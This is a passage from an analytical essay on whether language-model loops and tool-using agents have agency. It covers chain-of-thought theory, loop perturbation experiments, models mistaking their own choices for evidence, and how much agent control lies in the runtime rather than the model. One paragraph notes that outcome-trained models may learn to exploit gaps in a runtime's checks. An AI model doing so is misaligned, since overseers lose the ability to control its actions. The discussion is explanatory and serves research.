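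- **A polynomial number of steps** gives exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The last two results are Merrill and Sabharwal's. Their constructions assume logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention, in which each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects. They also assume that no position attends to itself, and they use a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it uses its tokens as memory, recording each move and each symbol written. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

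Merrill and Sabharwal's argument that linear steps help at all depends on the unproved belief about TC⁰. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, don't need that belief, although they keep similar assumptions about the network. They prove that, for any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)¹⁺ᵋ steps can solve problems that transformers with r(n) steps cannot. An immediate answer is a special case of using few steps, so the loop can solve some problems that no single pass can.

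These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, while every real context window is finite. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much compute in practice. Still, the theorems show that a loop using the same next-token function throughout can compute a function from prompt to final answer that no single pass computes.

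### Disturbing a loop

If the run-specific state is in the text, changing the text should change where a run ends up, and the change should last about as long as the text does. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested this mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, using loops of 30 steps. Each step generated a whole output rather than a single token. The "append" rule added each output to a growing transcript, the "replace" rule made the latest output the entire next context, and a third rule arranged the text as a dialogue. Kaplanski inserted text partway through a run, sorted the end states into clusters of similar texts, and compared each run with a matching undisturbed run.

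In append loops, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, from sampling alone. Inserting about 40 tokens (roughly two sentences) raised this to half the time, an increase of only some 15 percentage points. The largest increase Kaplanski measured above the baseline was about 32 points, with 400 tokens.

How often the change lasted depended on how much text the runtime kept. One version kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted text had usually dropped out before the end of the run. In that version, a 400-token insertion moved a run out of its original cluster and kept it out in about 36% of cases. When the runtime kept the full history, this happened in about 50% of cases with 400 tokens and 75 to 80% with 1,500.

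In the replace loops, inserted text became the next context, so the experimenter was overwriting the state. Nearly every insertion changed the outcome, which made the loops look extremely fragile. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the text for one step without saving it as the new state, the share of insertions that changed the outcome fell to between 12% and 32%. Both interventions are legitimate, but only the second is very informative about how the model responds to a disturbance.

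The clusters are coarse, and the only replication was on another small model from the same company, so the exact numbers may not carry over to today's models. The dependence on the update rule probably will, because it follows from the way the loop works. Any runtime that trims or summarises a long context also applies an update rule.

### The redescription objection

Someone who thinks of a language model as a static function may be unmoved by all this. Any system with a state can be written as

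s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

where s(t) is the state at time t, x(t) is whatever comes in from outside, and f is a rule that never changes. For a chat model, the state is the context, the outside input is the user's text plus the random seed, and the rule is "run the network and append a token". The formal definitions of chain of thought have exactly this shape. So the loop adds a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states, but no new function. A ball rolling down a hill has a trajectory too.

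The objection is right about f. But if it means that a single pass could compute everything the loop does, it is wrong for the reason Le and colleagues give. The longer computation may already be contained in f in the sense that every theorem of arithmetic is contained in the axioms, but the loop still has to carry it out, just as people still have to prove the theorems.

A second problem is that causal claims are about what happens when the system runs, while f is a rule that stays the same in every run. The sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" changed what Gemma and Qwen answered later, but a description of f alone would not include that sentence. To say what caused a particular answer, we need to know the states the system passed through before giving it.

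The objection is also too broad, because if a fixed f ruled out being an agent, there would be no agents. Bacteria and the Venus flytrap, which Shkolnikov mentions as simple systems with a persistent internal state, fit the same equation, and so does a person, given fixed laws of physics.

But these replies don't fully answer the objection. When we write an animal in this form, f is physics, and the strengths of the connections between its neurons are part of s, where experience can change them. In a frozen model, the weights are usually part of f. We can move them into s and add the equation Weights(t+1) = Weights(t), but this changes only the notation, because no intervention on any token will alter the weights at the next step. So if the weights are the rule, the answer to the fourth question is no for the token loop, whichever way we write it. The missing arrow from tokens to weights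 is a better argument for the sceptic than the fact that f is fixed.

### Does a loop through tokens count as recurrence?

A transformer has no recurrent connections within a single forward pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal trace its weakness on sequential problems to this lack. They suggest that each intermediate token can serve as "a kind of recurrent state". If recurrence means that a system carries forward and uses information from its own earlier processing, the token loop is recurrent, and the theorems show that it brings much of the expected benefit.

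This recurrence is unusually narrow, though. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token carries less than 16 bits, while the network's activity at each position consists of thousands of numbers. Later passes can also read cached activity from earlier positions, but each layer's results feed only the layers above it, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the output token. Because that token leaves the network before it is fed back in, an experimenter can replace it and a runtime can discard it.

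This probably wouldn't count as recurrence under theories that tie consciousness to physical feedback. Those theories concern the hardware's wiring, which is the same whether or not the runtime feeds the tokens back. For any fixed number of steps, one could also unfold the loop into a longer chain, as the unfolding argument does with recurrent networks. For intelligence, the functional sense of recurrence seems more relevant, because a model tracking the five cups needs the current order when the next rearrangement comes up.

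Shkolnikov warns against treating a long, connected run as a sign that the model is pursuing something. A model with no objective would also keep producing tokens until it happened to produce the one that ends the reply.

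## A model that acts: mistaking one's own choices for evidence

In the secret-number game, a token the model had sampled shaped its later answers. This causes trouble when the model treats its own choice as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, gives the hypothetical example of a fast-food chatbot that tells a user cheeseburgers are on the menu. The user replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees. When the user asks again, the chatbot goes back to cheeseburgers.

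They think this happens because the people who wrote the training text could see things the chatbot can't. The sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" is good evidence about the menu when someone standing at the counter writes it, but no evidence when a model that can't see the menu samples it. Once the sentence is in the context, the two cases look alike.

### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A hidden variable θ gives the number of the prize box, and the two values are equally likely. A demonstrator who knows θ always opens the prize box. A model then learns to predict what comes next in recordings of many such games, which leave out θ.

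The model predicts very well as a spectator. Before the demonstrator moves, it gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the demonstrator opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model plays in the demonstrator's place. It has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random, say box 1. That choice enters the history, where it looks just like a choice by the demonstrator, and the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The model would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2.

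If a frog turns up, this model can't revise its belief, because it had given that outcome a probability of zero. We can use a noisier game to see what happens after a bad outcome. In this game, the demonstrator picks the better box only 90% of the time. The better box holds a prize in three rounds out of four, and the other box does in one out of four. Someone refills the boxes after each round, and θ stays the same throughout.

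There are two ways to update on a choice a and an outcome o:

- **Choice as evidence:** p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)
- **Choice as intervention:** p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for each value of θ, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor p(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would have made this choice. The second formula omits it because θ had no influence on the model's choice, just as the weather has no influence on a barometer needle that someone has pinned.

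Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. If it counts its choice as evidence, the calculation is:

- Box 1 is better: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125
- Box 2 is better: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375

That gives box 1 a probability of 75%. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the two numbers are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and box 1 gets 25%. A frog in box 1 is evidence against box 1 being the better one, so the probability should fall. In the first calculation it rises, because the choice multiplies the odds on box 1 by nine and the frog only divides them by three. Under that calculation, every further frog from box 1 therefore triples the odds that box 1 is the better one.

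| Frogs found in box 1, with no prizes | Probability that box 1 is better, choices as evidence | Probability that box 1 is better, choices as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

These beliefs affect what the model does next. After finding one frog, a model that imitates the demonstrator and counts its own choices as evidence has a 70% chance of opening box 1 again. With the second formula, the chance is 30%.

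The first formula is still correct for a spectator. Someone who sees the demonstrator open box 1 and find a frog should assign 75% probability to box 1, because the demonstrator usually knows. A model makes a mistake if it keeps using this formula when it chooses the box itself.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a larger version, with five slot machines and a demonstrator who picks the best one 60% of the time. They ran each method three times for twenty rounds. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, one run played the third machine nineteen times and won five times, another stayed mostly on the second machine, and only one settled on the best. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs tried several machines and ended up mostly on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic predicts the pattern. Treating choices as interventions amounts to Thompson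 sampling, a strategy in which a player picks a guess about θ at random, weighted by its current probability, then acts as an expert would if the guess were true.

The problem disappears if the model observes θ directly, and becomes negligible if other observations soon reveal θ. How much it affects a language model therefore depends on how much of the writers' knowledge its training text doesn't reveal.

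There is direct evidence that language models rely heavily on their own text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted an agent's written reasoning about its next move on a grid and added one sentence. The sentence said that the agent had looked at the grid again, which it had not, and that its second-choice move was correct. When the agent had given its first choice a probability below 70%, the added sentence changed its preferred move every time. When that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases. This isn't quite the prize-or-frog mistake, because a sentence like that normally follows some real computation, so relying on it is often sensible. But the agent evidently had no dependable way to tell a finding from an unsupported claim in its own text.

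### Factual and counterfactual error signals

A network trained on recordings learns the first formula, because that formula gives the best predictions of the recordings. Ortega and colleagues propose a different training procedure:

1. The trainer draws a value of θ and shows it to the demonstrator but not to the model.
2. The model assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next choice. It then samples a choice of its own, which goes into the history.
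3. The demonstrator reveals what they would have done at this point. The model's error is −log of the probability it gave to that choice.
4. The environment responds to the model's own choice. Here the error is −log of the probability the model gave to that response.

Step 4 contains a *factual* error, about something that happened, while step 3 contains a *counterfactual* error, about a choice that nobody carried out.

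The procedure works because the model makes its choices without seeing θ, so those choices carry no information about θ beyond what earlier observations gave it. A network that treated its choices as further evidence about θ would make worse predictions, and training would correct this error. Ortega and colleagues prove that an ideal learner ends up with exactly the probabilities obtained by treating past choices as interventions. The trainer can then freeze the weights, and the model will still adapt during each new game as its history grows.

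The drawback is that the demonstrator has to be present. If the trainer has only a recording in which the demonstrator opened box 1, and the model picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't switch to another recording that begins with box 2, because θ may have been different in that game. More recordings don't solve this. Ortega and colleagues left learning without a demonstrator present as an open problem. Ordinary pretraining has the same problem, because a language model learns from text whose authors are not there to answer.

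In a conversation, the word "tacos" should count as evidence when the user types it and as an intervention when the model does. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating these as two different symbols, which gives the model more possible histories to learn. A history of three binary symbols has 8 possible values, but 64 if each symbol can come from either party. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, but plain next-token prediction on human text doesn't teach a model to use those marks to tell evidence from interventions.

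### Training on the results of actions

A model can also correct itself without a demonstrator if it trains on the results of its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a padlock made of 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so their games always ended with an open lock. A small transformer trained on these games learned the ten fixed digits and had to guess the rest. It also learned that the lock opens once the player stops flipping switches, which is true only of players who know the code.

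Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on games it had played itself, labelling the failures as failures. The model stopped predicting successes that didn't come, and the gap between its predictions of success and the truth shrank from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Its accuracy at opening the lock hardly moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, as one would expect, since practice can't reveal five random digits.

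Ortega and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. They warn that if a model's output goes into the next training corpus, relearning from that corpus will only confirm the model's delusions. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. The padlock data included whether the lock opened, whereas a web page full of a chatbot's guesses about the menu doesn't include the menu.

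Douglas and colleagues describe a second mistake, about the model's own future choices. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The model is trained on games by players who choose at random, so only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. If someone asks the model to play like a winner, it starts with a heart two times out of three, because that is how often winners did. Yet a model playing like a winner would always follow a first diamond with two more, so starting with a diamond would win every time. The model usually avoids this opening because the players in its training data rarely followed it with two more diamonds.

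Retraining on the model's own winning games fixes this too. The odds of opening with a diamond start at 1 to 2 and double with each round of retraining, becoming 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game of this general type if the original players tried every move at least occasionally. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first. But their measure of the underlying mistake did not fall steadily, and the theory guarantees a fall only in the long run.

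Something similar may happen when language models see their own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models do worse on long tasks when their earlier mistakes remain in the context. Keeping only the most recent turns improved performance, but prompting the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. This behavior makes sense for a predictor of human text, because text that already contains several mistakes probably contains more.

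The experiments by Douglas and colleagues used tiny models and toy games. Since then, training on a model's own attempts has become common. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes outcome checks on a model's own samples as widespread in training reasoning models. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. No demonstrator with hidden knowledge is involved. Ortega and colleagues point out that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning treats actions as interventions from the start, because it places the agent outside the model of the world. So their warning applies fully to a model trained only on existing text, and less to most of today's deployed models. It still partly applies to those models, because a check on the final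 answer penalises false confidence only when it leads to a wrong answer.

On-policy self-distillation, a newer method, is much like counterfactual teaching. As *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) explains it, a student model writes an answer, and then a frozen copy of the same model, which has been given a worked solution, supplies the probabilities it would have assigned to each next token. The solution corresponds to θ, and the informed copy corresponds to the demonstrator.

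The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that giving the teacher this extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms. According to *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), the more the teacher knows, the less uncertainty the student expresses. This drop in expressed uncertainty came with better scores in science questions, tool use and coding, but worse scores in mathematics.

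The boxes example suggests why. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is never lifts a lid to check, so a model that learns from the demonstrator sees no examples of checking. Treating its own choices as interventions prevents false confidence, but doesn't teach the model to check when it doesn't know.

### The case against passive learning

Animals have a mechanism for dealing with the problem that Ortega and colleagues describe. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the sensory areas, which use it to cancel the sensations that the movement should produce. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several mechanisms that current AI largely lacks, and suggests that it contributes to the sense of being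 in control of one's actions.

They call the training of current systems passive, meaning that someone other than the learner selects the data. Living things learn in a different order. A child handles breakable things before learning the word "fragile", while a robot built on a language model starts with the word and has to connect it to real cups. Animals also choose their own experiences, partly out of curiosity, and have needs from the start that make some outcomes good or bad for them.

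This is a strong case that animals learn differently, but a weaker one that passive learners must fail. Pezzulo and colleagues say that nobody knows whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations of some things, such as space. Some of their own evidence complicates the contrast, because not everything an animal knows about space comes from its own exploring. The brain's grid cells, which help an animal track its position, show organised activity before the animal has explored anywhere, so action calibrates a system that is already largely in place.

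Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, makes the stronger claim, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The example is from Murcia in Spain, where church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains both, since droughts there tend to end in rain and drive people to pray. On that account, prayer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. The correlation alone can't rule out that prayer causes rain.

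The argument then runs as follows:

1. Language models learn only statistical associations from their data.
2. Associations never settle which causal account is true.
3. A learner can therefore reach causal conclusions only if it starts with causal assumptions that it didn't get from the data.
4. Standard language models start with none, so they cannot learn or understand causal relations.

Tiehen infers from this that language models have no theory of mind, because understanding minds means understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. A model that has no concept of belief can't intend to produce a belief in a listener, so it can't assert anything on the account of speech Tiehen adopts. Tiehen grants that Pearl's claim is disputed and mainly works out what would follow if it were true.

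Pezzulo and colleagues think the missing piece is mostly interaction. Tiehen disagrees, noting that a robot body wouldn't guarantee causal understanding and that Pearl places most animals at the level of mere association even though they act all day. If Pearl is right, acting is not enough for causal understanding.

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) gives the sceptics some support by showing that transformers trained on next-token prediction don't learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text, and that more data and larger models don't fix this. But Arpit proposes a different training algorithm, and transformers trained with it did generalise to new conditions in the paper's test setting. So the fault can be fixed without giving the model a body or tools.

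### Learning to experiment from records

The first step of Tiehen's argument is the weakest, because passive data can include the results of experiments. If a church in Murcia had tossed a coin each month to decide whether to pray, someone reading its records two centuries later would still be reading the results of an experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make this point about scientific papers and accounts of debugging, both of which are common in the text that language models train on.

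They also tested what a passive learner can do with such records. Their first environment had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every episode. An expert spent five steps setting each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any of those recordings, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test.

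The trained agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far or following correlations. A follow-up showed that the agent had to intervene during the test, not just watch the variables. In another version with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five mattered, and it experimented on the right five even in combinations that had never come up in training.

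Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Four worked examples in the prompt covered two of these features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The experimenters also helped it considerably by selecting examples for how well they worked on the first two features and by giving it a list of possible actions to choose from.

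These agents avoided the prize-or-frog mistake because Lampinen's expert in the five-variable task started out not knowing the answer, whereas Ortega's demonstrator knew it and never had to look for it. Everything that guided the expert's choices was also in the recording, so no hidden variable like θ influenced them. In the formulas, p(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out, which makes the two updates identical. An imitator can safely use a spectator's formula if the person it imitates knew no more than the record shows.

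A model therefore learns more from records of experimenters who didn't know the answer than from records of experts who already did. The web contains plenty of both, and no one can say in general which kind is more common for a given question.

A defender of Tiehen could reply that the agent learned only a more elaborate association, between patterns of experimental results and rewarded actions. That is true of how it learned, but at test time its behaviour depended on which causal account was true, including one absent from the training data, and nobody had programmed causal assumptions into the network. It is hard to say what more an agent would have to do to show causal competence. Whether it *understands* causes is a further question, and Tiehen's conclusions about speech depend on the answer.

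Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to be more robust than models trained only passively. Their causal networks were small and free of loops, and their agents had only a few possible actions. So they have refuted the claim that passive training *cannot* produce causal competence, but haven't shown how much it produces in more complex environments.

### Having actions, or treating them as actions

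The two box-openers have the same boxes and the same moves, and they get the same results back, so the outputs of both affect their later inputs through the world. Yet one of them grows surer of box 1 with every frog. Both act, so acting can't be the difference between them. They differ in whether making a choice changes the system's estimate of θ before any result comes in.

Acting also matters because a system that can't act, and has no one to act for it, can't discover causal structure that its records and observations leave open. Lampinen's agent, for example, couldn't have found the link from D to E without intervening. But a history of acting is one of several ways to learn how to handle actions correctly. A model can learn this from reinforcement learning, from a demonstrator who corrects it as it plays, or from reading about people who had to find things out for themselves.

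An experiment can also test this difference by giving the model two versions of a game transcript that differ only in who made the choice, an informed demonstrator or the model itself. A model that handles its own actions correctly should predict a prize more confidently when the demonstrator chose. If its predictions are the same in both versions, it is treating its own choices as if someone else had made them.

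This makes attributing agency awkward. Abel and colleagues start from an account on which an agent must be the source of its own actions. The deluded model that opened the box meets this condition, since its sampling caused the box to open. Yet its predictions would be correct only if someone better informed had made the choice.

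## A tool-using agent run by an outer program

In the prize-or-frog game, the model's choice opened a box directly. In a working language agent, the model's choice has no effect until the runtime carries it out, and the runtime can also block it, repeat it or end the run. This makes it harder to say what controls the agent's behaviour.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a company's server is nearly full, and an engineer asks an agent to free 10 gigabytes without touching the backups. The agent has one tool that lists the sizes of folders and another that deletes files. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop of thought, action and observation, which prompting schemes such as ReAct made popular. Here it might run as follows:

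1. The runtime builds the context from the engineer's request, its own standing instructions and a description of the two tools.
2. The model produces a thought ("first find out what is using the space") and then an action, a call to the listing tool.
3. The runtime parses the call, checks it against a list of permitted actions and runs the tool.
4. The runtime adds the result to the context as an observation: backups 60 GB, logs 14 GB.
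5. The model, now working from the longer context, produces a call to delete logs more than a month old. The runtime deletes them and reports that it has removed 11 GB.
6. The model calls the listing tool again. The log folder now holds 3 GB.
7. The model produces an ordinary message with no tool call in it. The runtime treats this as the end of the task and shows the message to the engineer.

Runtimes often have other stopping rules, such as a maximum number of rounds or a spending limit, which end the run whatever the model has just produced.

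Four equations describe one round:

- Context = build(Runtime rules, History)
- Output = f(Weights, Context, Seed)
- New world = g(Old world, Output, Runtime rules)
- Observation = h(New world, Output, Runtime rules)

The runtime then adds the output and the observation to the history, and the next round begins. A single reply needs only the first two equations. The other two add arrows from the output to the world and from the world back to the context. In a single reply, the runtime's rules affect only what the model reads, but in the loop they also determine whether an output has any effect and what observation comes back.

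| Causal arrow | Single reply | Agent that can only look things up | Agent that can change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context → output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output → next context, by copying | No | Yes | Yes |
| World → next context, through a tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output → which facts the tool returns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output → state of the world → later observations | No | No | Yes |

Listing a folder changes what the agent observes without changing the files. If we intervene at the second step and replace "list the log folder" with "list the backup folder", the next observation changes. But if the agent asks about the log folder later, it gets the same number it would have got anyway. If we instead replace "delete the old logs" with "delete the old downloads", later listings change as well.

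The answer to the third of the four questions is yes for both tools, because the output affects later inputs by a path outside the runtime. But only the deleting tool lets the agent discover what its own actions do to the server, and only that tool can leave it with a mistake to work around. The distinction is not perfectly sharp in practice, because a search service may count each query towards a limit, so that one search makes a later one fail.

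The runtime can also remove the causal arrow from the model's output to the world. If the model had produced a call to delete the backups, a runtime with a rule against this would have blocked it and added "permission denied" to the context. The model's output would have been the same with or without the rule, but the rule, which is code outside the model, would have determined whether that output caused the loss of the backups.

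### Where control resides

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that the decisive question about an agent's design is where control resides. The "cut" is the boundary between the learned model and the engineered runtime, and anything that crosses it must be text the runtime can parse. The name comes from Descartes's division between mind and body, but the cut is a division in software and implies nothing about minds. Control is *exogenous* when the runtime or a person handles tasks such as setting permissions, formatting memory, retrying after an error and deciding when to stop, and *endogenous* when the learned model handles them.

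We can find out which part of an agent controls a decision by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose a tool call times out. One runtime automatically repeats any failed call three times. The retries still happen if we swap the model, but not if we delete the rule. A second runtime passes the error message to the model and waits. Swapping the model can change what happens next, because one model might try again and another might give up. So the runtime controls retries in the first agent and the model controls them in the second, even though both agents have the same tools and their logs might look identical.

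A strong cut has several advantages. People's writing records what they did after finding out what works, so a model trained on it starts with procedures that would be hard to learn by trial and error. Developers can log every tool call and change a permission without retraining anything. The main drawback is the sensitivity to the runtime already seen in SWE-agent. A model may look less capable than it is until somebody fixes the software around it.

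Brains have no boundary like the one between a language model and its runtime. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem use fast feedback to stabilise posture and breathing, while loops through the basal ganglia help to select among competing actions. The cortex adds flexible predictions, which influence these older controllers without replacing them. Each layer keeps its own internal state and learns in its own way, and signals about the body's condition reach the system continuously. In a language agent, even the amount of money a run has cost can affect the model's next output only if the runtime writes it into the context. Prediction in brains evolved because it improved control, whereas a language model first learns to predict text and developers add a control system afterwards.

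This seems right as a description, but it doesn't show that agents need to be built like brains. The paper doesn't claim that they do, because much of the brain's organisation may reflect evolutionary history rather than the requirements of intelligence. Language agents can also have layered control. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which language models steered a simulated humanoid by writing code while a separate controller kept it balanced. The cortex and brainstem divide the work in roughly the same way, although the connection between the robot's layers is much narrower.

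Moving control out of the model can even improve performance. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new controls that let it adjust movement speeds and send several commands without another model response between them, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The sample is small, but the improvement is large, and it came from letting the runtime do more between model calls.

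Training moves control from the runtime to the model. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tool calls. A model trained this way can learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error, so the runtime no longer needs a rule for each. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that the cut exists however the model was trained, but that this kind of training weakens it. The cut remains because messages still cross the boundary as text, but it is weaker because the runtime makes fewer of the decisions.

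This makes oversight harder, because a developer can read and edit a stopping rule but can't easily do the same with a stopping habit spread across billions of weights. A model trained heavily on outcomes may also learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. The cautious alternative is to give the model no tools and use it only as an adviser. Even then, the model can have some control through its advice, since an engineer who trusts it may delete whatever it recommends deleting.

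Whether a model is an agent depends more on whether it controls the tool use than on how many tools it has. Suppose a runtime follows a fixed script of fifty tool calls and uses the model only to fill in the file names. The model chooses none of those fifty actions. A model with one tool is more plausibly making decisions if it determines whether to use the tool, when to try again and when the job is done. Decision-making is one of the capacities in Chai and Railton's profile of agency.

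### Agency of the whole system

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) draw on systems theory, the study of how complex wholes emerge from the interactions of their parts, to argue that agency can belong to a whole system of models, tools and people. On this view, we don't have to choose between the model and the runtime. Miehling and colleagues also think that developers who look only at individual models underestimate both what agentic systems can do and how risky they are.

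Miehling and colleagues define "functional agency" by three conditions, which all come in degrees. The system has to generate actions directed towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes. They rate a language model low on the second because they think it has only correlations between prompts and responses. Lampinen's experiments with agents that learned from recordings how to experiment suggest that this rating is too pessimistic. But Miehling and colleagues also argue that a system can have a capacity that none of its components has alone, and that point doesn't depend on the rating.

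Suppose, in the server task, that the log folder had filled up again within a minute because a faulty program kept writing to it. The second listing would have shown 14 GB, so the context would have contained evidence that deleting logs doesn't free space for long. The weights couldn't have contained that fact, because it is about one server on one afternoon. The runtime would have stored it without using it, but the agent as a whole would have had it in a form that could affect its next action.

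The systems view makes agency too easy to find. Miehling and colleagues include in the system a human who sets the task, answers questions and approves some of the actions. Any group that includes a person can pursue goals, because the person can. To find out whether the artificial part has agency, we should remove the engineer after the first message and ask which of the three conditions the rest of the system still meets. The server agent would still choose its own means. The goal came from the engineer, but that doesn't matter on this definition, because functional agency requires freedom over means and not over ends.

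Causal accounts of agency more specifically require an intention that leads to the action in the right way. The best candidate in the server task is the plan in the agent's written thoughts. Like the secret word in a game of Hangman, the plan exists only in the context of this run, where the model wrote it and the runtime preserved it. We can test whether the plan causes the action by changing "delete old logs" to "delete old downloads". If that changes what the agent deletes, the plan is a cause, but if the agent still deletes the logs, the plan only described the action. The explanations in the secret-number game were invented, so we can't assume that the plan is a cause without testing it.

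### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one runtime and 70.3% with another. It was the first model to reach 100%.

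The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, described the two runtimes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested that earlier model. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features that the developer designed for the model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, a procedure called compaction.

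ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. The adapter runs also cost less at every level, so the higher scores didn't come from more computation. The top row is the most surprising, because the gap was 61.5 points even though, with effort set to "none", there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Presumably most of the gap came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

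OpenAI had found much the same thing in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official runtime at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The runtime also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later tests support its diagnosis.

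The same report contains an example of control moving from the outer program into the model. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to rely on retained reasoning, which the official runtime didn't provide. This mismatch between the weights and the program around them caused part of what looked like poor play.

### What to credit to the model

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right to credit the harness for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, since the weights were the same in both runs, but it goes too far in ruling out the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test, and it reached only 38.3%. The game sets were not identical, but a gap of about 60 points between two models with such similar support must be largely due to the models.

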